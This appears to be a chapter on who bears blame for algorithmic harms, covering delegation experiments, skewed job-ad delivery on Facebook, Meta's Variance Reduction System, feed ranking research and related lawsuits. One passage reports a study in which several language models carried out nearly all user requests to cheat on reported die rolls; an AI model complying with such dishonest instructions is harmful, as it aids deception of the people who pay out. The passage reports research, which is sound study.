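Responses to online stories can't show how a real jury would decide. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment all had degrees and worked alone from a one-paragraph description. Jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers dispute what the records mean, and argue with each other. Their verdict form would not normally list the AI, so nobody knows how many would privately blame it. Both sets of experiments also lack a correct answer to compare with, so they can show that blame moved, but the claim that it moved to the wrong person needs a separate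 argument.

### Delegating to avoid blame

People may hand over a decision partly to avoid the blame for it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to another person. Those affected could then punish the people involved. When the second person chose the unfair division, those affected mainly punished that person, and avoiding punishment was a strong reason to delegate.

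A machine cannot take punishment in this way, but it can let people cheat without saying explicitly what they want. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls for payment. Reporting a one earned 1 cent and reporting a six earned 6 cents, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

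| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people produced almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes this easier to avoid. The participants may still have understood the consequences. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were right. Nobody in these experiments punished the participants, so the results don't show whether vague instructions would protect anyone from other people's blame.

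In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked more of machines than of people. Human agents often refused to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. When a machine does obey, replacing an employee with it removes someone who might have refused. It also removes the second person whom Bartling and Fischbacher's participants punished, so there is good reason to look harder at whoever gave the instruction.

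### Checks against misplaced blame

Anyone investigating a harm can use these findings to test a first impression:

- **Wait for the records.** The operator's mistake is often visible on the first day, while a design fault may take months to find.
- **Name the people behind the machine's behaviour.** Rewrite "the algorithm refused her" to say who chose its goal, its training data and its limits. If someone set a target such as "maximise profit", ask what they expected the machine to do to reach it.
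- **Ask what each person should and could have done.** Find out whether they had a duty to prevent the harm and a realistic chance of doing so. In Nguyen and colleagues' second phase, jurors usually gave at least as much fault to the party with more of these features, so the questions do help people rank fault consistently.
- **Change who made the mistake.** Imagine that a person had done what the machine did, or that a second machine had been supervising it. If the blame changes, there should be a reason besides the swap.
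- **Account for the machine's share.** Anyone who thinks the AI was 15 percent at fault should say whose choices that 15 percent represents before giving it to somebody else.
- **Try other operators.** Put several equally trained people in the same situation, with the same information and time. If most of them make the same mistake, look at the design, the training and the workload.

The bank can easily run the last check. A manager who wants to discipline the clerk for refusing the fruit picker could slip similar applications into other clerks' queues. If nine out of ten clerks also refuse them, punishing this one won't help the next seasonal worker who applies.

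## Advertising: when the platform chooses who sees the ad

The fruit picker knows that the bank refused her, but if Facebook never shows her an ad for a job, she has no refusal to complain about. Suppose the ski resort where she works in winter pays for a Facebook ad for lift mechanics, a better-paid job that comes with training. The resort would happily hire a woman, and it tells Facebook that any adult in the area may see the ad. Whether she sees it depends on several further decisions, most of which the resort doesn't make.

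### From the employer to the viewer

The advertiser chooses who may see an ad (*ad targeting*), and the platform automatically chooses which of those people do see it (*ad delivery*). Platforms need both because an advertiser's budget seldom covers everyone eligible.

| Step | In the job ad | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Text and picture | "Lift mechanics wanted", with a photo | The resort |
| Budget and goal | $700, for as many clicks as possible | The resort |
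| Targeting | Any adult in the area | The resort, with the platform's tools |
| Bid | What to offer for this viewer | Usually the platform's software |
| Predicted response | The chance that this viewer clicks | The platform's software |
| Auction and delivery | Which ad this viewer gets | The platform's software |

Each time Facebook has a space to fill, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to compare them:

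total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose the software bids $2 for a click and gives the resort's ad a quality score worth 1 cent. For a man with a predicted 2 percent chance of clicking, the ad is worth 5 cents. For a woman with a predicted 1.5 percent chance, it is worth 4 cents. If the best rival ad is worth 4.5 cents for both of them, the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't. Rival ads vary, so the resort would still win some auctions for women, but fewer than for men. The resort would not know why, because Meta doesn't show advertisers the bids or the predictions.

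Meta builds the ad delivery software and uses it on the public, so it is both maker and deployer. No person reviews each choice about who sees an ad before it takes effect, as a loan clerk would with a loan decision.

### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

Prices can skew the audience even if the software predicts that men and women will respond equally. Suppose 1,000 views by men cost $5 and 1,000 views by women cost $7, because shops bid more to reach women.

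| How the software spends $700 | Views by men | Views by women |
|---|---|---|
| Half the money on each group | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Equal numbers of views | 58,333 | 58,333 |
| As many views as possible | 140,000 | 0 |

Showing the ad to equal numbers of men and women would get the resort about 3,300 fewer views than splitting the money evenly between them. Software that buys the most views for the budget would not balance the numbers, and if enough men are online, it would show the ad only to men.

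*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a real case of this from Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who studied ads for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted a gender-neutral audience, but the ads went mostly to men because competition had made women more expensive to reach. This outcome didn't require anyone involved to hold a belief about women and science.

Corpus and Koenecke list two other causes. The software may rely on stereotypes when it predicts which users will find an ad relevant. Groups may actually differ in how often they respond to an ad.

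Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) separated the platform's part in the skew from the advertiser's by running ads for different jobs with identical targeting and comparing the audiences. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 percent Black. If the only cause were that women cost more to reach, all three ads should have gone mostly to men. The large differences suggest that the way the software handled each ad's content affected who saw it. The comparison can't show whether the software was stereotyping people or correctly predicting what they would click on.

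### Who could foresee the skew, and who could prevent it

| | Before the research | After it | Means of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resort | Little reason to expect skew | Could expect it | Few |
| Meta | Could have found it in its own records | Knew of it | Could change the software |
| The fruit picker | No reason to expect it | Could suspect it, but not for a given ad | None |

An employer that saw a mostly male audience in 2018 might reasonably have concluded that women weren't interested, because it could see only its own ads. Meta could have compared thousands of ads with the same targeting, much as the bank could have found a pattern in its totals that no clerk could see. Meta also had some warning that ad delivery could go wrong in this way. Corpus and Koenecke note that Sweeney showed in 2013 that Google's system was more likely to deliver arrest-record ads for Black names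 than for white ones.

By 2021 outsiders were raising the problem with Facebook directly. The campaign group Global Witness placed job ads in Britain without targeting any particular group. According to theHRDirector's *International NGO alleges Facebook is using discriminatory algorithms to promote job adverts*, 96 percent of the people who saw the ad for mechanics were men, and 95 percent of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses were women. In *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, Global Witness says it asked Facebook to explain the results and got no explanation. After that, Meta could hardly claim to be surprised that a job ad was skewed, even if it could not have predicted which one.

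Employers can now expect the problem too, but they have trouble fixing it. Changing the picture may not be enough. Brody describes a construction union that bought ads featuring women, but their audience was still two-thirds male. A more promising method is to split the budget and run a separate campaign for each group. Corpus and Koenecke tried this with a state agency whose Google ads, for a website that helps people start businesses, had gone disproportionately to men. They targeted users whom Google had labelled male or female, but designed the split so that the ads could also reach users whose gender Google could not infer. Advertisers cannot target those users directly. This design reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only the two labelled groups.

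The resort can't copy them because platforms don't let American advertisers target by gender or other demographic traits in ads for jobs, housing or credit. The restriction stops employers from deliberately hiding a job from women, but it also stops them from spending extra to reach women. The resort could still advertise somewhere else. Brody reports that when researchers ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, they found a statistically significant gender bias in delivery only on Facebook. That result also makes it harder to argue that skew is unavoidable in online advertising.

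### Meta's variance reduction system

In 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over racial disparities in the delivery of housing ads. Meta settled and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads.

The system compares two shares for each group. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the ad views, for any advertiser, that people in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. For gender,

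variance = ½ × (|eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for men + the same for women).

The resort's 70,000 male and 50,000 female views give delivery ratios of about 58.3 and 41.7 percent. If men and women each make up 50 percent of the eligible audience, the variance is 8.3 percent, the share of views that would have to move from men to women to match that audience. When the variance is too high, the software raises or lowers the bid for certain viewers. It estimates variance by race from people's surnames and postcodes.

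The settlement required 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views to have a gender variance of no more than 10 percent, and 81 percent to meet the same limit for race. It also set a stricter 5 percent limit for a smaller share of ads. The resort's ad would meet the 10 percent limit but not the 5 percent limit.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Labelling an ad as housing switches the system on, but Meta may reject a housing ad without that label, so they used ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. They tested the six ads for both race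 and gender on three different audiences, which made 36 pairs.

The system reduced racial variance from above 10 percent in all 18 race tests to below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender variance was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests even without the system. With the system, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent, so advertisers pay for the correction to Meta's software.

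One part of the method is biased in the system's favour. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The results still show that the system pulled very different ads towards a similar audience, which is most of what it was supposed to do.

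The more serious criticisms concern what the settlement counted:

- **Views instead of people.** An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfectly equal audience by this measure.
- **No protection against levelling down.** The resort's ad could go from 70,000 male and 50,000 female views to 50,000 of each without any woman gaining. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on.
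- **Every ad counts the same, whatever its size.** In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81 percent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that it did.

The loss of reach was avoidable. When the researchers divided a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the four campaigns generally reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign using Meta's system. Advertisers often can't split their budgets this way themselves, but Meta already estimates the information it would need to do so.

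The resort would probably get a weaker version of the remedy. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black, compared with 55 to 60 percent with a job or credit label and 60 to 65 percent with no label. The job and credit results were still outside the 10 percent limit for housing. This was only one ad, but the result is consistent with the lack of a settlement target for jobs.

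The settlement was due to expire in June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, it no longer requires Meta to keep the system running, even for housing.

### Section 230 and claims about ad tools

American platforms have a defence that banks and carmakers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Under the test that courts commonly use, a claim fails if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

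Meta argues that Section 230 protects it because advertisers supply the ads. This argument is strongest when an ad's content causes the harm. An ad for a mechanic's job harms nobody who reads it, but the complaint is that the platform kept it from some people. Two appeal courts let such claims proceed in 2023. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, a federal court revived a claim over tools that allegedly let housing advertisers exclude people by protected characteristics. In the other case, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Californian, alleged that Facebook did not show her insurance ads because of her age and gender. According to The Verge Today's *Facebook biased ad algorithm aclu court*, the court likened Facebook's ad tools to those of Roommates.com, a website that had lost Section 230 protection because its drop-down menus offered discriminatory choices.

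Those cases focused heavily on the targeting tools, where the advertiser also makes a choice. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* is about delivery alone. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public universities disproportionately to white users. It relies on a 2024 academic study that, Brody writes, used neutral targeting. The Center says the alleged steering matters because for-profit colleges often charge high fees and leave students with heavy debts and poor job prospects.

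In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, of 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissing the case. On Section 230, she reasoned that the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from what the colleges had written. She considered it irrelevant that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

The local law also helps people who never saw an ad and so don't know they have a claim, because it lets a public interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, here Black users of Facebook and Instagram in Washington. Under the consumer protection law, the group doesn't have to show that Meta misled any particular person or, for several of the alleged violations, that Meta acted with intent. The group must still connect a specific practice to the disparity.

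The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations are true, because at that stage a judge must assume they are. In September 2026 the plaintiff's lawyers still described the case as ongoing in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, and did not mention a later ruling.

### Meta's defence

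According to Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case against Meta, the company says that it gives people the ads most relevant to them and that differences even out at scale. The argument about relevance is a serious one. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women are eligible to see the resort's ad, and the resort can afford 100,000 views at the same price for everyone. If 2 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women would click, showing the ad only to men brings 2,000 clicks. An even split brings 1,500, so the resort loses a quarter of its clicks by treating men and women equally, even though the software's predictions are perfect.

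However, 1,000 of the women would also have clicked, and under the first arrangement none of them sees the ad. Brody answers Meta with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court case about segregated railway dining cars. The court held that a railway could not justify refusing a passenger by pointing out that it served people like him on average. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody asks for an ad the way a passenger asks for a seat. But it is a good answer to the claim that differences even out, because showing another woman an ad for a nursery nurse doesn't help the fruit picker get the mechanic's job.

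Meta has a stronger argument about who suffered a loss. It told the Washington court that the complaint contained no figures for how many Black users there had received the college ads, or how many had then attended such a college and done worse as a result. The same difficulty would arise at the resort. Suppose women miss 20,000 views, 1 percent of those would have led to a click, and one click in 20 would have led to an application. Women would then submit ten fewer applications. If the resort hires one applicant in 20, women lose half a job on average, and nobody can identify which woman would have been hired. A claim for damages suits this kind of harm poorly, and an order to change the software would be a better remedy.

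European equality bodies have found against Meta without having to identify such a person. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta's delivery of job ads was prohibited indirect sex discrimination. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the institute also found Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping. Such a duty would remove much of the advantage a platform gains by not checking.

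France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, came to a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, it recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta rejected the finding. The watchdog has limited power to enforce its recommendations. According to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), it settles disputes outside the courts, mainly by mediating and making recommendations, and can also submit observations to judges. A French applicant who wants compensation would still have to go to court.

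### When the advertiser hands over the rest

The resort in the example still wrote its own ad and chose who was eligible to see it, but advertisers can leave more of these decisions to software. Imana and colleagues mention Meta's Advantage+ tools, which configure campaigns and divide budgets for advertisers. Suppose the resort goes further and supplies only its web address, $700 and the goal of getting the most applications for the money, while software writes the text and picks the audience.

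The resort would still be responsible for the goal and for easy checks. If the software writes 200 versions of the ad, someone can read them all in about half an hour at ten seconds each. A manager who doesn't read them is in much the same position as the T-shirt seller who never read his word list. If the software writes a new version for every viewer, no one can read them all, and the resort would need to set limits beforehand, such as a wage and job description that the software can't alter. It could also check how many women the ad had reached once the first $50 was spent, and stop the campaign if there were hardly any.

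Meta would bear more of the responsibility, because it could no longer say that the advertiser had chosen the audience. It might also lose some of its protection under Section 230, which covers information that someone else provided. If Meta's software invented a false claim about the resort's wages, a court would have to decide whether the resort counted as having provided that claim. The resort might also be liable, since the ad promotes its jobs and it could have read the text before approving it.

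Scam ads raise a different problem. The advertiser intends the harm and is clearly to blame, but has usually disappeared, so victims look to the platform. Section 230 is a stronger defence here than in the job cases, because the harm comes from what the scammer wrote. Lawyers can try to avoid this defence by suing over the platform's own conduct. Tech Newsday's *Meta sued over alleged profits from scam advertising on Facebook* describes a spring 2026 complaint alleging that Meta profited from scam ads and manipulated its public ad database so that regulators would see cleaner results. Nobody has proved these allegations in court.

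The auction formula is another reason to examine the platform's role, because it favours showing an ad to the people most likely to respond. For a scam, those may be the people most likely to fall for it. If one user in 1,000 would fall for a fake investment, 10,000 randomly chosen views would produce about ten victims. If the delivery software finds a group in which one in 100 would, the same number of views would produce about 100, without the scammer needing to know who these people are.

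## Recommendation: when a ranking system chooses what people see

Facebook's software also chooses the order of the posts between the ads. Suppose the fruit picker opens the app and two new posts mention the ski town. A neighbour has shared photos of the first snow, and a member of a local group has blamed seasonal workers for the town's high rents. The software puts the post about rents at the top, although nobody at Facebook has read either post.

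### How a feed gets its order

A *recommendation system* is software that selects posts, videos or products for each person and puts them in order. Social media companies mostly use *engagement ranking*, which favours whatever a person is likely to react to. The software predicts the chance that the viewer will like a post, react angrily to it or comment on it. It then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. With illustrative weights of 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 15 for a comment, the two posts score as follows:

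| | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow photos | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Post about rents | 5% | 5% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.75 |

The post about rents scores two and a half times as high as the snow photos, even though the photos are twice as likely to get a like. Engineers decided that comments were valuable, and people often comment because they disagree. As a result, the system promotes arguments about seasonal workers, though nobody at the company decided that it should.

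Even if the engineers give angry reactions a weight of zero, the post about rents still comes first, by 0.50 to 0.25, because of its comments. To put the other post first, they would also have to cut the weight of a comment below 2.5.

Executives set the goal, such as more conversation, and engineers turn it into weights. Creators write the posts and learn from experience which kinds spread. Users supply the behaviour that the software learns from. If the fruit picker writes an angry reply defending seasonal workers, the software counts it as interest and may show her more posts like the one she replied to. Moderators remove posts that break the rules, but the post about rents doesn't break any.

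Facebook's real weights were more complicated. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the company would prioritise posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports from leaked documents that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, a reply to an event invitation 15 and a comment of at least about five words 30. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 when the people interacting belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 when they were strangers. On that scale the snow photos score 0.45, if interactions between neighbours count in full. The post about rents ranks above them among group members, with 0.60, but below them among strangers, with 0.36.

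### When Facebook replaced its news editors

No person checks each post in a feed before it appears, but people did once check Trending, Facebook's list of news topics. In May 2016 critics accused the list's editors of political bias. The company found no evidence of systematic bias, but said in *Search FYI* that it wanted its staff to make fewer individual decisions and the list to reach more people. On 26 August it laid off the editors and gave their checking to engineers. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* describes how the work changed.

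| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding popular topics | Software | Software |
| Approving a topic | Editors verified it, using other news sources | Engineers accepted it if it had at least three recent articles, or one article and five related posts |
| Choosing the news story to show | Software, but editors could reject its choice | Software |

The next day, Trending carried a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Post then followed the list on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September, and found five fake stories and three badly inaccurate ones. The Post had no similar count from when the editors worked on the list, so the audit can't show how much worse it had become.

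A person still approved every topic, but now checked whether enough people were writing about a story instead of whether it was true. Three websites that copied the same hoax would satisfy the new rule. Facebook said its reviewers had mistaken the Kelly story for a real one, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016). It also said the story had met the conditions for acceptance. If so, the reviewers followed their instructions, and most of the blame belongs to the managers who approved those instructions. A former member of the Trending team told the Post the fake stories were "beyond predictable".

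Facebook dropped its Trending feature in June 2018. The feature was still available in only five countries and accounted for less than 1.5 percent of clicks to news publishers, according to *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018).

### What ranking does to a feed and its readers

To measure what engagement ranking adds, researchers need to know what people would have seen without it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

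The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest-first tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side, by 0.24. Users said they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first ones, by 0.18.

Ranking doesn't make every part of a feed more extreme. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another comparison of feeds on Twitter, reports that news links made up 0.94 percent of tweets in the ranked feed and 3.26 percent in the chronological one, and that the ranked feed's news came from less extreme sources.

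Other researchers tested whether a different feed changes the people who read it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method on three platforms to test five rankings. One favoured compassionate posts over insults, and another added news from reliable outlets. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, without changing the ranking.

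| Change to the feed | Participants and length | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile political posts moved down or up | 1,256 people on X, ten days | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100, or fell by 2.5 |
| Five alternative rankings | 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | The gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100 |
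| Algorithmic feed switched on or off | 4,965 people on X, seven weeks | Switching it on moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; switching it off had no comparable effect |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on support for political violence. However, their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. It also couldn't change what creators chose to post, which a platform can do by rewarding different posts.

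The experiments also weaken the argument that a calmer feed would hurt a platform's business. Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in how much people used X. In the six-month experiment, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Users did report slightly worse experiences, mainly under the ranking that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

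### What a platform can find out about its own ranking

A platform can run much larger experiments than outsiders can. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The smallest difference that researchers can distinguish from chance is about 0.09 standard deviations with 1,000 people in each group, and about 0.002 with two million in each. Platforms can get this precision for anything the software records about everyone, such as clicks, but not for feelings that people have to report in a survey.

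In 2017 a Facebook employee warned that giving emoji reactions more weight than likes could fill feeds with controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links attracted more clicks when the comments on them were negative. By April 2019 European political parties were telling the company that its new ranking rewarded attacks. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tactics, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

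The company also had a partial remedy. Its data scientists proposed that it stop boosting posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to a manager's memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it reduced engagement too much. By then, more divisive feeds were foreseeable and partly preventable. It is harder to say whether leaving the boost in place was careless, because the Learned Hand test would compare Facebook's lost engagement with a harm spread thinly across the public, and nobody has reliably estimated that harm.

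Facebook's defenders have two good points. A company spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The Cato Institute notes that people used the "Love" reaction 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so "Love" had far more influence on the ranking overall. But angry reactions could still raise some posts more than others. In the example, they add 0.25 to the score of the post about rents and only 0.05 to the score of the snow photos. Facebook cut the weight of "Angry" to zero in 2020. Metz reports that staff had discussed with the communications team whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

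Knowing that a feed makes politics angrier is also different from foreseeing that it will lead a particular reader to violence, and the difference matters in several of the lawsuits below.

### What users can prevent

The fruit picker can hide the post about rents, leave the group or, on some platforms, switch to a chronological feed, but she first has to notice that the ranking is affecting what she sees. In the experiment with hostile posts on X, 74 percent of participants noticed no impact on their experience, though that figure includes people whose feeds stayed the same. Participants had no other feed to compare with their own.

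A control may also have too little influence on the ranking. Suppose a video app adds one point for each weight-loss video a teenager watches to the end and subtracts ten each time she taps "not interested". If she has watched 40 and taps the button twice, the total is still 20 points in favour of showing her more.

Turning the ranking off may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and that users kept following such accounts after switching back to a chronological feed. This may be why earlier experiments that moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed found no effect on their political attitudes.

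A platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry, but contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and about as much hostility towards them. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility reduced this problem. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of posts might do better.

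### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

American courts disagree about whether ranking is a platform's own conduct or part of publishing other people's posts, which Section 230 generally protects.

The Supreme Court declined to decide what Section 230 covers in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez in Paris in 2015, and her family sued because YouTube recommended the group's videos. The court decided the case on the same day as *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. In *Taamneh*, it held that the platforms had not knowingly given substantial help to that attack, partly because their software treated Islamic State posts like any others. It then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court.

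Lower courts have since reached opposite answers.

- **Anderson v. TikTok (2024).** Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves, that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it.
- **M.P. v. Meta (2025).** A white supremacist murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim alleged that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise him. Another federal appeals court dismissed her claim because arranging and ranking other people's content is part of publishing it.
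- **Patterson v. Meta (2025).** Relatives of people murdered in a racist attack at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 sued several platforms. A New York appeals court dismissed their claims by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects ranking if it is publishing, and that the First Amendment protects it if it is the platform's own speech.

The argument for treating ranking as the platform's conduct is that TikTok's software, not the person who filmed the blackout challenge, sent the video to Nylah Anderson. The opposing argument is that ranking is part of publishing, as when an editor puts a story on the front page. Every feed has some order, even a chronological one, so a platform that loses its protection by ordering posts has hardly any protection left.

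The dilemma in *Patterson* is a serious obstacle for victims but may not apply to every feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to put in a feed as protected speech, but left open whether the same protection applies when software responds only to how users behave. An engineer who gives comments a weight of 15 may not be expressing an opinion about rents or seasonal workers.

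Unlike the claims about job ads, the Charleston and Buffalo claims depended on what the posts communicated, because the relatives had to argue that racist posts persuaded the killers. *Anderson* falls between these two kinds of claim, because the video was dangerous but the complaint was also about showing it to a child.

Even without Section 230, the relatives would have trouble proving that the ranking caused the murders. Experiments that measure the average effect on thousands of users can't show what led one man to kill. The relatives would need evidence of what he saw and how it changed him.

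### The social-media trials of 2026

A lawsuit over the design of an app can avoid some of these problems, because the injured person does not have to object to any particular post. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, said that both had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn of the risks (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The companies denied that their platforms were addictive and pointed to their safety features, such as tools for parents.

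| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (70 percent) | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube (30 percent) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

The jury's award is weak evidence about ranking itself. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that Kaley blamed recommendation algorithms together with autoplay and constant notifications, and the award doesn't separate them.

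The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict does not decide the more than 1,500 similar cases, but it may influence settlements.

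The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection laws and failed to protect children from sexual predators. California has also passed a law to keep potentially addictive features away from users under 16. Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it in court in November 2026.

### European duties to assess and reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, whether or not an injured person sues. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess serious risks from their services every year, including risks to mental health, children and public debate. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

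The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings about feed design in 2026.

| Month | Platform | Alleged problem |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including a feed that never ends |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
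| November | TikTok | Recommendations that draw people into repeated videos about subjects such as sadness or body image |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Fines can reach 6 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum for Meta at $12 billion.

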